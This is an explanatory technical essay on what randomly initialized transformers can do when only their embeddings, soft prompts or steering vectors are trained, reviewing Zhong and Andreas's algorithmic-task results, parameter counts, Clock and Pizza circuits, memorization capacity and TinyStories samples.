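# What randomly initialized transformers can do when only their inputs or embeddings are trained

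## The question, and which parts of a transformer are trained

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current large language models. Its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, start out random, and pretraining adjusts them on a large body of text until the network predicts text well. Researchers who want to know what a pretrained model can do often keep those weights fixed and optimize something much smaller. For example, suppose an evaluator is testing whether a model can find routes through a grid, and the model scores poorly when given written instructions. The evaluator then freezes every weight, puts 20 extra vectors in front of the input, and adjusts those vectors by gradient descent on example grids. The score rises sharply, and because no weight has changed, the evaluator concludes that the model could already do the task and had lacked only the right input.

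Nordby's *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) turned this inference into a measurement. It measures a behavior's distance from the model by the number of trained vectors needed to produce it, from "natural" (one vector) to distant (hundreds). On one test task, finding routes on small grids, training 16 vectors reduced the prediction error of a pretrained 70-million-parameter model from 4.00 to 0.68. Nordby takes success on this task to imply that the model has a latent ability to track the state of the board. But training the vectors took about 43 million tokens of grid data, far more than an ordinary prompt could convey.

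Now suppose the evaluator runs a random-weights control, repeating the procedure on an untrained copy with the same architecture and randomly initialized weights. If the score rises there too, pretraining cannot explain that gain. The optimized vectors may have absorbed a solution from the examples, or a random network with this architecture may already perform enough computation for a well-chosen input to exploit. Either explanation could also account for part of the gain in the pretrained model. The dispute is therefore over whether the ability is latent, meaning that the pretrained weights already compute it and a suitable input brings it out, or taught, meaning that the optimized vectors themselves supply it. Nordby's experiments used only pretrained models, so they cannot distinguish latent ability from taught ability.

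*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) reports perfect accuracy on several algorithmic tasks from transformers whose internal layers stayed random. It concludes that some algorithmic capabilities exist in transformers before any training. This applies the evaluator's inference consistently, but if a random network "has" modular addition, then having an ability in this sense tells us little about what a model learned.

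A falling error does not always mean that a model is solving the task. In Nordby's chess experiment, the smallest model's error dropped from 2.99 to 0.99 with 512 vectors, but even the best-scoring model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the vectors had mostly improved surface features such as move formatting, and doubts that the models had any significant latent chess ability.

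Current work raises the same question about larger models. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026), 256 trained vectors moved the predictions of a frozen 20-billion-parameter model most of the way to those of a teacher trained with reinforcement learning, mainly by making the frozen model check intermediate results. Written instructions with the same intent did not reproduce the effect. This leaves it unclear how much the vectors added, even though a pretrained model could plausibly already check its work.

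### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The token embedding table holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The length of these vectors is the model's width, written $d$. Since attention on its own takes no account of word order, many models also have a positional embedding table, with one vector for each place in the sequence. In the design that Zhong and Andreas use, the vector entering the first layer at position $i$ is the sum of the two:

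$$h_i^{(0)} = E_{\text{token}}[x_i] + E_{\text{pos}}[i]$$

A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions. Three weight matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value, and the match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ determines how much of the value at $j$ flows to $i$:

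$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{k})}{\sum_r \exp(q_i \cdot k_r/\sqrt{k})}, \qquad t_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the denominator makes the attention from each position add up to one. Most models run several such "heads" in parallel. In a model that generates text from left to right, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so vectors placed at the front can influence everything after them.

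The feed-forward part takes the vector at each position separately, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Both parts add their output to the vector they received, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token. A softmax, the same exponentiate-and-normalize step as in attention, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

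Random initialization sets a transformer's weights before training begins. Zhong and Andreas follow GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and draw most weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02, using a smaller standard deviation for the feed-forward layers. Pretraining then uses gradient descent on a large dataset to adjust all the weights, raising the probability of each actual next token. A random transformer skips this stage, so its internal layers keep their initial random weights.

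### What each intervention trains

This section compares the interventions using one example model size, with 24 layers, a width of 1,024, and a vocabulary of 200 tokens. That vocabulary is very small for natural language but large enough for arithmetic or bracket matching. In the usual layout, the model's layers contain about 302 million weights, all of which stay frozen in what follows.

In embedding-only training, Zhong and Andreas minimize the ordinary next-token loss by adjusting only the embeddings at the network's input and the unembedding at its output. The two token tables have 200 × 1,024 entries each, or 409,600 trained parameters in total. Zhong and Andreas also train the positional table, which adds 1,024 parameters per position. Training can therefore change both the vector that represents each token at the input and how the final layer's output is converted into an answer.

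A soft prompt leaves all the embedding tables unchanged. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) train only a short block of vectors placed before the embedded input. These vectors have the same width as token embeddings but need not match any token. Twenty of them at width 1,024 come to 20,480 numbers. Twenty is a realistic choice because Lester and colleagues saw only marginal gains from longer prompts. The survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) reports that their T5-Large model stopped improving at the same length, about 20,000 trained numbers. With Lester and colleagues' largest model, which has 11 billion parameters, prompts matched ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights on a set of language-understanding tasks, and even a single vector gave strong results.

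Prefix-tuning, introduced by Li and Liang (2021) in *Prefix-Tuning*, extends the idea to every layer by training each attention layer's keys and values at the prefix positions. With a soft prompt, the network computes these keys and values itself. A prefix of 20 positions in a network of 24 layers, with a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each, has 983,040 trained numbers. Li and Liang trained 250,000 to 500,000 numbers on a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, which matches the same calculation for prefixes of 5 and 10 positions. Optimizing the prefix directly proved unstable, so during training they generated it from a smaller matrix through an auxiliary network, which they then discarded.

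A steering vector is a single vector added to the residual stream, so it takes up no position in the sequence. In the notation of *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), the result is $x + \alpha d$, where $d$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. At one layer, the vector has 1,024 numbers. Researchers often obtain it without optimizing any output. They average the model's activations over texts that show some trait, then subtract the average over texts that lack it. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) also uses the weights of a linear classifier trained to tell the two groups of activations apart.

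| Intervention | What the optimizer may change | Calculation | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding-only training | Token embedding and unembedding tables (positional table extra) | 2 × 200 × 1,024 | 409,600 |
| Soft prompt | 20 vectors before the input | 20 × 1,024 | 20,480 |
| Prefix-tuning | Keys and values at 20 positions in every layer | 20 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 | 983,040 |
| Steering vector | One vector added at one layer | 1,024 | 1,024 |

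Gradient descent can also find a steering vector, which again raises the question of whether the ability was already in the model. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, trained one vector per sentence so that a frozen GPT-2 of width 768 would output exactly that sentence. An earlier version of the experiment, from 2019, used recurrent networks, according to *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026). The GPT-2 vectors reproduced the sentences perfectly when added in the middle layers, scoring 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. They scored only 34 when added at the embedding layer, and only 7 when added just before the unembedding. Subramani and colleagues hypothesize that the information needed to produce the sentence is already in the model. But each vector was trained to produce a particular sentence, so at least the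 choice of sentence came from the vector. The poor scores near the output suggest that the vector depends on the layers above it to turn that choice into text.

Any written prompt is also a soft prompt, because its token embeddings are one possible setting of the free vectors. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) point out in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that any soft prompt is also a prefix, with the deeper vectors set to whatever the model would have computed at those positions. The reverse does not hold, and the prefix's extra freedom helps in practice. When Li and Liang had GPT-2 write restaurant descriptions from data tables, a full prefix scored 69.7 BLEU, against 62.2 for ten vectors at the input layer only. They call the weaker variant "embedding-only", although it is a soft prompt and leaves the model's embedding table unchanged.

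Embedding-only training, as Zhong and Andreas define it, does not fit on this ladder. It trains the embeddings of the task's own tokens and a readout, and an evaluator with a soft prompt can change neither. A random transformer that succeeds with trained embeddings and a trained readout might therefore fail with a soft prompt, so its success is only indirect evidence about what such an evaluator could do.

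Nordby prefers soft prompts for evaluation partly because they act only at the model's input. LoRA, which adds small trained updates to the weights, changes the model's internal operation and may introduce capabilities that the original lacked. Nordby makes the same objection to prefix-tuning because it reaches into the inner layers. Lester and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe prompt tuning as "leaving the function fixed". That description is accurate, but a fixed function can still run a solution supplied through its input, as an interpreter runs a program, so we can't tell from the description alone whether a solution came from the model or the prompt.

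### Earlier work on frozen and random networks

Machine learning has used frozen random networks for decades, mostly with the trained part at the output rather than the input. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, trace one line of this work to the random features of Rahimi and Recht in 2007 and 2008, which made kernel methods (a family of techniques based on similarity between data points) practical on large datasets. A related approach, the extreme learning machine, passes data through frozen random layers and fits a single linear readout on top, which is enough in principle to approximate any continuous function.

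Reservoir computing does the same for sequences. The reservoir is a recurrent network, which updates an internal state as each input arrives, and its random weights stay fixed. According to *Deep Randomized Neural Networks* (2020), it expands the input history into many nonlinear features, which make the problem easier for a linear readout to solve. Several groups arrived at the idea at about the same time, under names such as echo state networks and liquid state machines. *An introduction to reservoir computing* (2024) notes that one reservoir can serve many tasks, each with its own readout. Similarly, one frozen language model can be used with many soft prompts.

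What the frozen part of a transformer must do depends on which part is trained. A trained readout can select and combine whatever useful signals the random network happens to produce. If only the input is trained, the frozen network must itself combine the trained vectors with the query and produce the answer in an output format that training has not adjusted. Embedding-only training changes both the input and the output, and Zhong and Andreas describe reservoir computing as the special case in which only the unembedding is trained.

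Lottery tickets come from research on pruning, which deletes weights from a network. Frankle and Carbin proposed that a large random network contains small subnetworks, called winning tickets, that can match the full network's performance when trained on their own. Zhou and colleagues and Ramanujan and colleagues later found subnetworks inside random networks that performed well with no weight training at all. Pruning still changes the network's function by finding and deleting connections, while input training keeps them all.

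The closest earlier work is on adversarial reprogramming, which Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) introduced in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* as an attack on image classifiers. They placed a small picture of a handwritten digit in the middle of a larger image and trained the surrounding pixels, which they called the program, until a frozen network built to recognize objects classified digits instead. The first ten object labels stood for the ten digits. They also explained that the frozen network must combine the program and the picture nonlinearly. In a linear network, the program adds the same constant to the output whatever the digit, so it can favor one answer but cannot change how the network processes the picture.

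As a control, Elsayed and colleagues compared six pretrained networks with six untrained ones that had random weights. The pretrained networks reached 95 to 98 percent accuracy on unseen digits. One untrained network reached 93 percent, but the other five scored between 10 and 45 percent, where guessing gives 10. The researchers took the gap as evidence that the original training matters, but added that the random networks might have failed for a simple reason such as badly scaled weights.

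That suspicion was largely right. In *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, Englert and Lazić (2022) noticed that the standard code left the networks' batch normalization layers, which rescale signals between layers, with default settings that made them do nothing. They passed one batch of 50 random-noise images through each untrained network, let those layers record the actual signal sizes, and then froze everything. When the digit was blended faintly into the program instead of framed by it, five of the six untrained networks then reached 89 to 92 percent accuracy, and the sixth reached 72 percent. An untrained network used as a control may therefore fail only because it was poorly initialized.

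Englert and Lazić also proved that the method works for random two-layer networks on a simple two-class problem, provided the network is no wider than its input. Their program suppresses the neurons that push toward the wrong answer and leaves the others alone, in effect pruning the network through its input. None of these networks used attention, and Englert and Lazić left transformers to future work.

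## Arithmetic, retrieval and bracket matching with only the embeddings trained

Zhong and Andreas trained two-layer transformers of width 1,024 on four small tasks, updating only the embeddings and leaving the layers' 25.2 million random weights frozen. They repeated each experiment from ten random initializations and report the median accuracy, so the scores describe a typical random network.

### The four tasks

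In modular addition, the input is two numbers between 0 and 198, each a single token, and the answer is the remainder when their sum is divided by 199. For example, 150 and 100 sum to 250, so the answer is 51. There are 199 × 199 = 39,601 possible pairs. Zhong and Andreas shuffled these once, trained on 95 percent of them, and kept the other 5 percent (about 1,980 pairs) for testing.

In the retrieval task, often called "needle in a haystack", the input is a list of up to 30 marker-value pairs followed by one of the markers, and the network must return that marker's value. Given a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b, the answer is 2. The pairings change from one list to the next, so the network has to find the answer in its input. A marker is represented by one token in the list and a different token at the end. The two tokens have separate rows in the embedding table, which are unrelated before training.

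In the decimal addition task, the network adds two ten-digit numbers, with one token per digit, and produces the sum one digit at a time. Zhong and Andreas reversed the digits, so the units come first and each carry moves in the direction of generation. With two-digit numbers, for example, 39 + 71 would become 9 3 1 7, and the answer 110 would become 0 1 1.

The last task is to decide whether a string of up to 60 brackets is balanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. For example, (())() is balanced and (())( is not. Nearly all random strings are unbalanced and easy to reject, so two thirds of the strings started out balanced. The generator then corrupted many strings by swapping or flipping a few brackets.

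For retrieval, decimal addition and bracket matching, each of the 10,000 training steps used a batch of 1,000 newly generated examples. Only modular addition had a fixed training set.

### Accuracy at two widths

The table gives median test accuracy. The "random" columns show random transformers after embedding-only training. The LSTM is a recurrent network with all its weights trained.

| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | LSTM, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
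|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Retrieval | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Decimal addition | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.0% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Brackets | 100.0% | 92.3% | 100.0% | 87.3% | 100.0% |

The wide random transformers solved all the tasks, and on decimal addition they beat a fully trained LSTM by a large margin. Zhong and Andreas take this as a sign that the transformer architecture itself suits such tasks. The table doesn't include a frozen LSTM with trained embeddings, which would have been a closer comparison.

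Most bracket strings are easy to classify without selective attention. Zhong and Andreas tested a network of width 512 in which a plain running sum over earlier positions replaced attention, and it scored 97.3 percent on brackets but only 17.7 percent on retrieval and 26.4 percent on decimal addition. Only the last few percent on brackets are therefore a real test, so the 87.3 percent scored by the random network of width 16 is less impressive than it looks. The wide random transformer's lead over the fully trained one on brackets probably means little, since Zhong and Andreas blame the trained network's 92.3 percent on poorly chosen training settings.

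Depth matters as much as width. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) repeated the ten-digit addition task with 50,000 training pairs. A random transformer with two layers again scored 100 percent, but the score fell to 23.5 percent with eight layers and 22.9 percent with 16. They trace this to a known problem, rank collapse, in which random layers make the vectors at different positions more and more alike. Once the vectors for two digits are nearly the same, a trained readout can barely distinguish them. On Wikipedia text, the covariance between the vectors of different tokens rose from 0.002 in a two-layer random transformer to 0.054 in one with 32 layers.

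*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports similar trouble with a frozen random transformer of six layers and width 5,376. The network only partly learned copying and addition, and its loss on a third task stayed at chance level for 50,000 steps. The perfect scores therefore hold for shallow, wide networks, and there is no reason to expect them from a random network as deep as a modern language model unless someone rescales its layers to prevent the collapse.

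### Training only some of the tables

Embedding-only training changes three tables. To see which ones matter, Zhong and Andreas repeated the experiments at width 1,024 with some of the tables also left random.

| Task | Unembedding only | Input embeddings only | Token embeddings and unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, training pairs | 47.9% | 68.3% | 100.0% |
| Modular addition, test pairs | 0.4% | 1.2% | 100.0% |
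| Retrieval | 17.7% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| Decimal addition | 27.3% | 100.0% | 48.5% |
| Brackets | 92.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Training only the unembedding, as in reservoir computing, did not solve any of the tasks. Its retrieval score of 17.7 percent is close to what a network could get by guessing if it detected which values were in the list but not which marker each belonged to. Picking one of those values at random would score about 13 percent, because some lists have only one or two pairs, and picking a value that occurs twice would score slightly higher. So the random layers passed along the contents of the list, but without training at the input they did not match the final marker to its partner.

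With random positional vectors (last column), accuracy on decimal addition dropped to 48.5 percent. To add two numbers, the network must combine matching digits, such as the third digit of each, which are eleven places apart. Trained positional vectors can direct attention to the matching digit, but random ones lack the pattern needed to do so. Modular addition has only two input numbers and their order doesn't matter, so using random positional vectors made no difference.

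In the middle column, only the input embeddings were trained, while the layers and the unembedding stayed random. Accuracy was still 100 percent on retrieval, decimal addition and bracket matching, so these tasks don't require a trained unembedding. This setup is the closest to a soft prompt, which also leaves the unembedding unchanged, but a soft prompt doesn't change the embeddings of the task's own tokens either.

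Modular addition is the exception. With only its input embeddings trained, the network got 68.3 percent of the training pairs right but only 1.2 percent of the test pairs, where guessing gives 0.5 percent. It had memorized most of the training pairs and learned almost nothing that applied to new ones.

This failure is visible only because of the fixed split. The network saw the same 37,621 training pairs 5,000 times each, so it could improve its training score by memorizing individual answers. Memorizing would almost never help with decimal addition, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers and training covered at most ten million of them. A high score on fresh addition examples therefore already measures generalization. Had Zhong and Andreas reported only training accuracy, the input-only method would have seemed to mostly solve modular addition. An evaluator who trains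 a prompt on a small set of examples and scores it on the same set can likewise mistake memorization for generalization.

Zhong and Andreas do not explain why modular addition in particular needs a trained unembedding, but the structure of the tasks suggests a reason. In retrieval, every possible answer is also a token in the input. Training can adjust that token's vector so that, after the random layers, it gives a high score to the right row of the random unembedding. Brackets have only two possible answers, and decimal addition has eleven (ten digits and an end marker). Modular addition has 199 answers, and none of them appears in the input as such. The network must compute each answer from two vectors that are each used in 198 other sums, and the result must point in the arbitrary direction that the random unembedding assigns to that answer. Training the unembedding can fit these directions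 to what the frozen layers produce.

### Circles and induction heads

Zhong and Andreas then examined the trained embeddings. For modular addition, they projected the 199 number vectors onto two of their principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most, and the numbers formed a circle. Fully trained networks arrange numbers the same way, and a network can use this circle to add with a remainder.

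*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the procedure in a fully trained one-layer transformer. The embedding places the number $a$ at the angle $wa$ on a circle, with coordinates $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$. The step size is $w = 2\pi k/199$ for some whole number $k$, so 199 steps lead back to the start. With $k = 1$, the number 150 sits at 271.4 degrees and 100 at 180.9 degrees. Their angles add up to 452.3 degrees, which is one full turn plus 92.3 degrees, the angle of 51. Because a full turn leads back to the same point, the model doesn't need a separate step to subtract 199.

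To add angles, the network needs the identity

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

and the matching one for the sine. Both call for multiplying a quantity from one token by a quantity from the other. Attention can do this, since it multiplies values by weights that themselves depend on the tokens. The unembedding then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$Q_{abc} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

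which is largest when $c$ is the correct remainder. On a single circle, the score for 52 would be only slightly below the score for 51. Trained networks therefore use several circles with different values of $k$, which agree only on the right answer.

This is the "Clock" algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, an earlier paper that shares two authors with the work on random transformers, found that some networks use a different method. A "Pizza" network averages the two vectors instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average points in the direction $w(a+b)/2$ (or directly opposite), and simple nonlinear functions such as absolute values can turn this into the direction of the answer. The length of the average depends on how far apart the two numbers are, which leaves a trace in the scores:

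$$Q_{abc} = \big|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

If $a$ and $b$ are opposite points on the circle, their average is at the center and this score is zero for every answer, so a Pizza network also needs several circles.

Zhong and colleagues proposed two measurements to tell the methods apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the first number's vector and in the second's. It is near 1 for a Pizza network, which treats the two alike. Distance irrelevance measures how little the score of the correct answer depends on $a-b$, and should be high for a Clock network. Their example Clock network had a gradient symmetricity of 0.33 and a distance irrelevance of 0.85, while their example Pizza network had 0.99 and 0.17.

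The random transformer scored 0.88 on both gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. Zhong and Andreas call this "consistent with a Clock-like solution", but only the distance irrelevance clearly fits. The gradient symmetricity is much closer to that of the Pizza example, and Zhong and colleagues had proposed using high values to rule out the Clock. The random transformer may combine the two methods or use another.

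Later work makes the distinction between Clock and Pizza less important. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of fully trained networks and found that the supposed Clock and Pizza architectures build nearly the same representation in their first layer, a disc like the one that vector averaging produces. It concludes that the pure Clock does not arise in practice, and that neither measurement always separates the two architectures. The random transformer clearly has circular embeddings, but exactly what its frozen layers compute from them is still unsettled.

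In the retrieval task, Zhong and Andreas found attention patterns that resemble induction heads, which are well known from trained language models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. In the random transformer's first layer, each value attended to the marker just before it, so the position holding 2 also carried information about b. In the second layer, the final b attended to that position and retrieved the 2.

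It may seem surprising that random weights can match b with b. Up to a constant, the match between the query at a position with vector $x$ and the key at a position with vector $y$ is

$$s(x, y) = (W_Q x)\cdot(W_K y).$$

Embedding-only training leaves the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ fixed but can change the vectors $x$ and $y$. With only 30 markers and 1,024 entries per vector, it has enough freedom to find vectors that make $s$ high for matching pairs and low for all others. Training the vectors can therefore achieve the same result as training the matrices.

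An experiment by Dong and colleagues supports this account. They froze only the query and key matrices at random values and trained everything else. The network still formed an induction head and scored 97 percent on retrieval with up to 30 pairs. When they replaced attention with a fixed random pattern that did not depend on the input, the score fell to 11 percent. Retrieval therefore requires attention that depends on the input, but the query and key matrices that compute it can be random.

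### Was the circuit already there?

Zhong and Andreas ask whether transformers are good at such tasks because the architecture makes the abilities easy to learn or because the abilities are "already implemented" in the random network. They argue that successful embedding-only training supports the second explanation. If the layers never change, they reason, the frozen network must already compute the right function "up to a choice of encoding scheme", and training only finds that scheme.

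But finding the code is also learning, and it involves many trained numbers. For modular addition, the appendix lists 99,328 entries for each token table, which is 97 rows of 1,024, too few for the task's 199 numbers. With one row per number, the two token tables have 203,776 entries each, and the positional table adds 5,120, for a total of 412,672. The complete answer table has 39,601 entries, so training could adjust more than ten numbers for every answer, or five by the appendix's lower count. The embeddings have ample room to hold the whole answer table, so a perfect score on the training pairs would not be evidence of a circuit.

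The typical random transformer answered all 1,980 held-out pairs correctly, whereas guessing would get about ten right. Memorization can't explain this result, because a table of memorized answers would contain nothing about these pairs. The trained vectors and frozen layers must together implement a rule that extends to new pairs.

In bracket matching, the network has too few trained parameters to store a lookup table. The four tokens need 4,096 numbers at the input and 4,096 at the output, and 80 positions add another 81,920, for a total of 90,112. There are about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ bracket strings of length 60 or less. In an ablation, the network also reached 100 percent accuracy with random positional vectors, which left only 8,192 trained numbers. Held-out accuracy adds less evidence against memorization here than in modular addition, because nearly every long string in training was already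 new.

But a short rule fits easily into 8,192 numbers, which leaves open how much of it the frozen layers supply. Zhong and Andreas describe how a two-layer transformer could check brackets. The embedding marks an opening bracket as +1 and a closing one as −1. At each position, the first layer averages the marks so far, and the second layer finds the position with the lowest average. The string is balanced if that position is the last one and its average is zero. They offer this as a proof that the task is solvable, and did not find it in the random networks. In such a scheme, the embedding would provide the two marks, and the frozen layers would have to do the averaging, the search and the final comparison.

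Modular addition provides the best argument that something useful exists before training, because the random frozen layers must contribute a real interaction between the two numbers. An embedding table handles each token separately, so it can't combine $a$ with $b$. Suppose the frozen layers only added up a contribution from each number, so that the score for answer $c$ was $f_c(a) + g_c(b)$. To be right every time, the network would have to score $c = a+b$ higher than $c = a+b+1$ for every pair, so the first score would also have a higher total over all 39,601 pairs. But the two totals are equal. For any fixed $a$, as $b$ runs through its 199 values, $a+b$ takes every possible remainder exactly once, and so does $a+b+1$. The same holds for any fixed $b$. Therefore no choice of embeddings could make such a network work.

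This does not show that the frozen layers implement modular addition, because most of what distinguishes that task from others is the order of the numbers around the circle, which comes from training. In the random network, the vector for 7 is no closer to the vector for 8 than to any other. If someone shuffled the meanings of the 199 tokens, the same frozen layers would work equally well with the rows of the trained tables shuffled to match. Multiplication is a less artificial example. Because 199 is prime, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 199 is the same as adding modulo 198 after relabeling the numbers. A random transformer that "already implements" addition in this sense should therefore also implement multiplication, and only the trained tables would determine which of the two it performs.

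The same holds for retrieval, where the random layers can compare two vectors, but training has to establish that the b at the end of the list corresponds to the b inside it.

Other evidence suggests that a good encoding can contain much of the solution. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) compares ways of representing the numbers for a feed-forward network that learns addition modulo 113. When each number had its own unrelated vector, the network first memorized the training pairs, then generalized suddenly after a long delay. Generalization improved steadily from the start when the vectors already contained Fourier features, the waves from which the circle is built. Representing the numbers in binary also made learning addition smoother, but it did not help in the same way with multiplication, so the useful encoding depends on the task.

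The random network's collapse at width 16 fits either explanation. A fully trained network of that width reached 97.2 percent on modular addition, so the task does not need a large network. The random network may have failed because it had too few random features to include any suitable ones. But shrinking the network also cut the number of trained values in its embeddings from 412,672 to 6,448, so it may equally have failed because training had too little to adjust.

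The phrase "already implemented" also applies to far more than these four tasks. Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) prove in *Fixed Universal Transformers* that a wide enough random transformer without feed-forward layers can imitate any smaller one through its embedding alone. By this standard, a single random network implements every function the smaller networks can compute, so saying that it implements modular addition does not distinguish that function from the others.

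## Memorization, story writing and circuit imitation: where embedding-only training falls short

In each of the four algorithmic tasks, one short rule covers every case, so the trained embeddings don't need to store much information. Zhong and Andreas also tested random transformers on three tasks with no such rule: recalling arbitrary answers, writing children's stories, and imitating another random network. Embedding-only training performed much worse than full training on all three.

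### Recalling random answers

In the memorization task, the input is a pair of tokens, each from its own set of 512, and the answer is one of 512 values. The answer to each of the 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairs is chosen at random, so the network has to store every answer and can't predict the answers to unseen pairs. Zhong and Andreas trained two-layer transformers of width 128 on all the pairs for 21,000 passes, by which point accuracy had leveled off. The fully trained network recalled 80.5 percent of the answers. The random network with trained embeddings recalled 4.5 percent, compared with the 0.2 percent expected from guessing.

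The two networks had different numbers of parameters to train, so Zhong and Andreas also compare them by bits stored per trained parameter. Picking out one of 512 values takes $\log_2 512 = 9$ bits, which gives

$$\text{bits per trained parameter} = \frac{\text{accuracy} \times 262{,}144 \times 9}{\text{trained parameters}}.$$

| | Fully trained | Embeddings only |
|---|---|---|
| Answers recalled | 211,131 (80.54%) | 11,875 (4.53%) |
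| Bits stored, at 9 per answer | 1,900,177 | 106,876 |
| Trained parameters | 659,584 | 262,784 |
| Bits per trained parameter | 2.88 | 0.41 |

The random network scored low partly because it had fewer parameters to train and partly because each one stored about a seventh as much as one in the fully trained network. If its 262,784 trainable parameters had each stored as much as those in the fully trained network, it would have stored 32 percent of the answers.

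Even 0.41 is generous. Someone rebuilding the table from the random network's answers would also need to know which 95 percent of them to replace. If $a$ is the accuracy and $H(a)$ is the number of bits needed to mark an answer as right or wrong, each pair saves only

$$9 - H(a) - (1-a)\log_2 511$$

bits. That comes to 0.14 bits per trained parameter for the random network and 2.60 for the fully trained one. Neither count gives any credit when a network ranks the right answer second. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoid both problems by measuring how much the network's probabilities would help to compress the data. They estimate about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, and 3.99 for a fully trained model with two layers and width 128, almost exactly the size that Zhong and Andreas used.

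Dong and colleagues reran the memorization task with different parts of the network frozen. With the query and key matrices frozen at random values and everything else trained, the network recalled 69 percent of the answers and stored 2.25 bits per trained parameter. With the feed-forward layers frozen instead, it recalled 19 percent and stored 1.13 bits. The fully trained network recalled 100 percent and stored 2.98 bits. Feed-forward layers therefore seem to store most of what an ordinary transformer memorizes, and embedding-only training leaves them random.

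But embedding tables can store a lot when the layers that read them are trained too. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained one-layer transformers on random facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. With 16,640 subjects and three relations, the smallest network that learned all 49,920 facts had 99 percent of its parameters in the embedding table and only 4,617 elsewhere. It still stored about two bits per parameter.

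Each subject in that experiment had only three facts, which its own row in the embedding table could hold. In Zhong and Andreas's task, every input token takes part in 512 facts, and the answer depends on the combination of tokens. Basareh and colleagues tried something similar, keeping 9,216 facts but moving from 9,216 subjects with one relation to 96 subjects with 96 relations. The smallest sufficient width rose from 6 to 45. By their formula for network size, the share of parameters outside the embedding table rose from about 1 percent to 74 percent. So when a few tokens combine into many facts, most of the trained parameters are in the layers, which embedding-only training cannot change.

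Zhong and Andreas conclude from the memorization results that input embeddings can hold much of a model's knowledge. A recall rate of 4.5 percent is weak support for this, and the better evidence, from Basareh and colleagues, comes from networks with trained layers. But the 0.41-bit figure might rise with better training settings. Basareh and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate and batch size made transformers look far less efficient than a wider search did. Zhong and Andreas used the same learning rate and weight decay for all their transformers on synthetic tasks.

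### Writing stories

TinyStories is a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated for training small language models. Zhong and Andreas trained two- and four-layer transformers on it with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. The best fully trained model reached a loss of 1.35, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about four equally likely tokens ($e^{1.35} \approx 3.9$). A random transformer of width 512 with trained embeddings reached 2.64, equivalent to about 14 tokens.

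That random transformer had about 10 million trained parameters, yet it did only about as well as a fully trained model of width 32 with 0.7 million. Nearly all of the smaller model's parameters are also embeddings, with 640,000 entries in its two token tables and only about 25,000 weights in its two layers. Training those 25,000 weights made up for having embeddings one sixteenth as wide as the random transformer's.

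Adding random layers did not help either. The two-layer random transformers reached lower losses than the four-layer ones. Rank collapse is a likely cause, since Dong and colleagues found that the vectors of different tokens were already more alike with four random layers than with two. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) traces the collapse to attention that spreads evenly over all tokens, so that every position receives the same average. It proposes a strong residual connection, which carries each position's own vector past the attention step. Its theory closely matched measurements on TinyStories text in an untrained BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. The four-layer models may therefore have done worse because their random layers were badly scaled, in which case their losses would be weak evidence of what additional random layers could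 contribute.

Zhong and Andreas print two samples from the random transformer. In the prompt, a boy named Max has just built his tallest block tower yet, and the text stops at the word "Suddenly". The fully trained model continues with a little sister who wants to play with the blocks, a quarrel and a reconciliation. In one of the random transformer's versions, "Max saw a loud noise coming from the tower" and then feels proud of himself in sentence after sentence. In the other, the tower falls and Max hurts his knee. A confused passage follows in which Max doesn't want to share something with Max, and he then learns that "sharing is caring".

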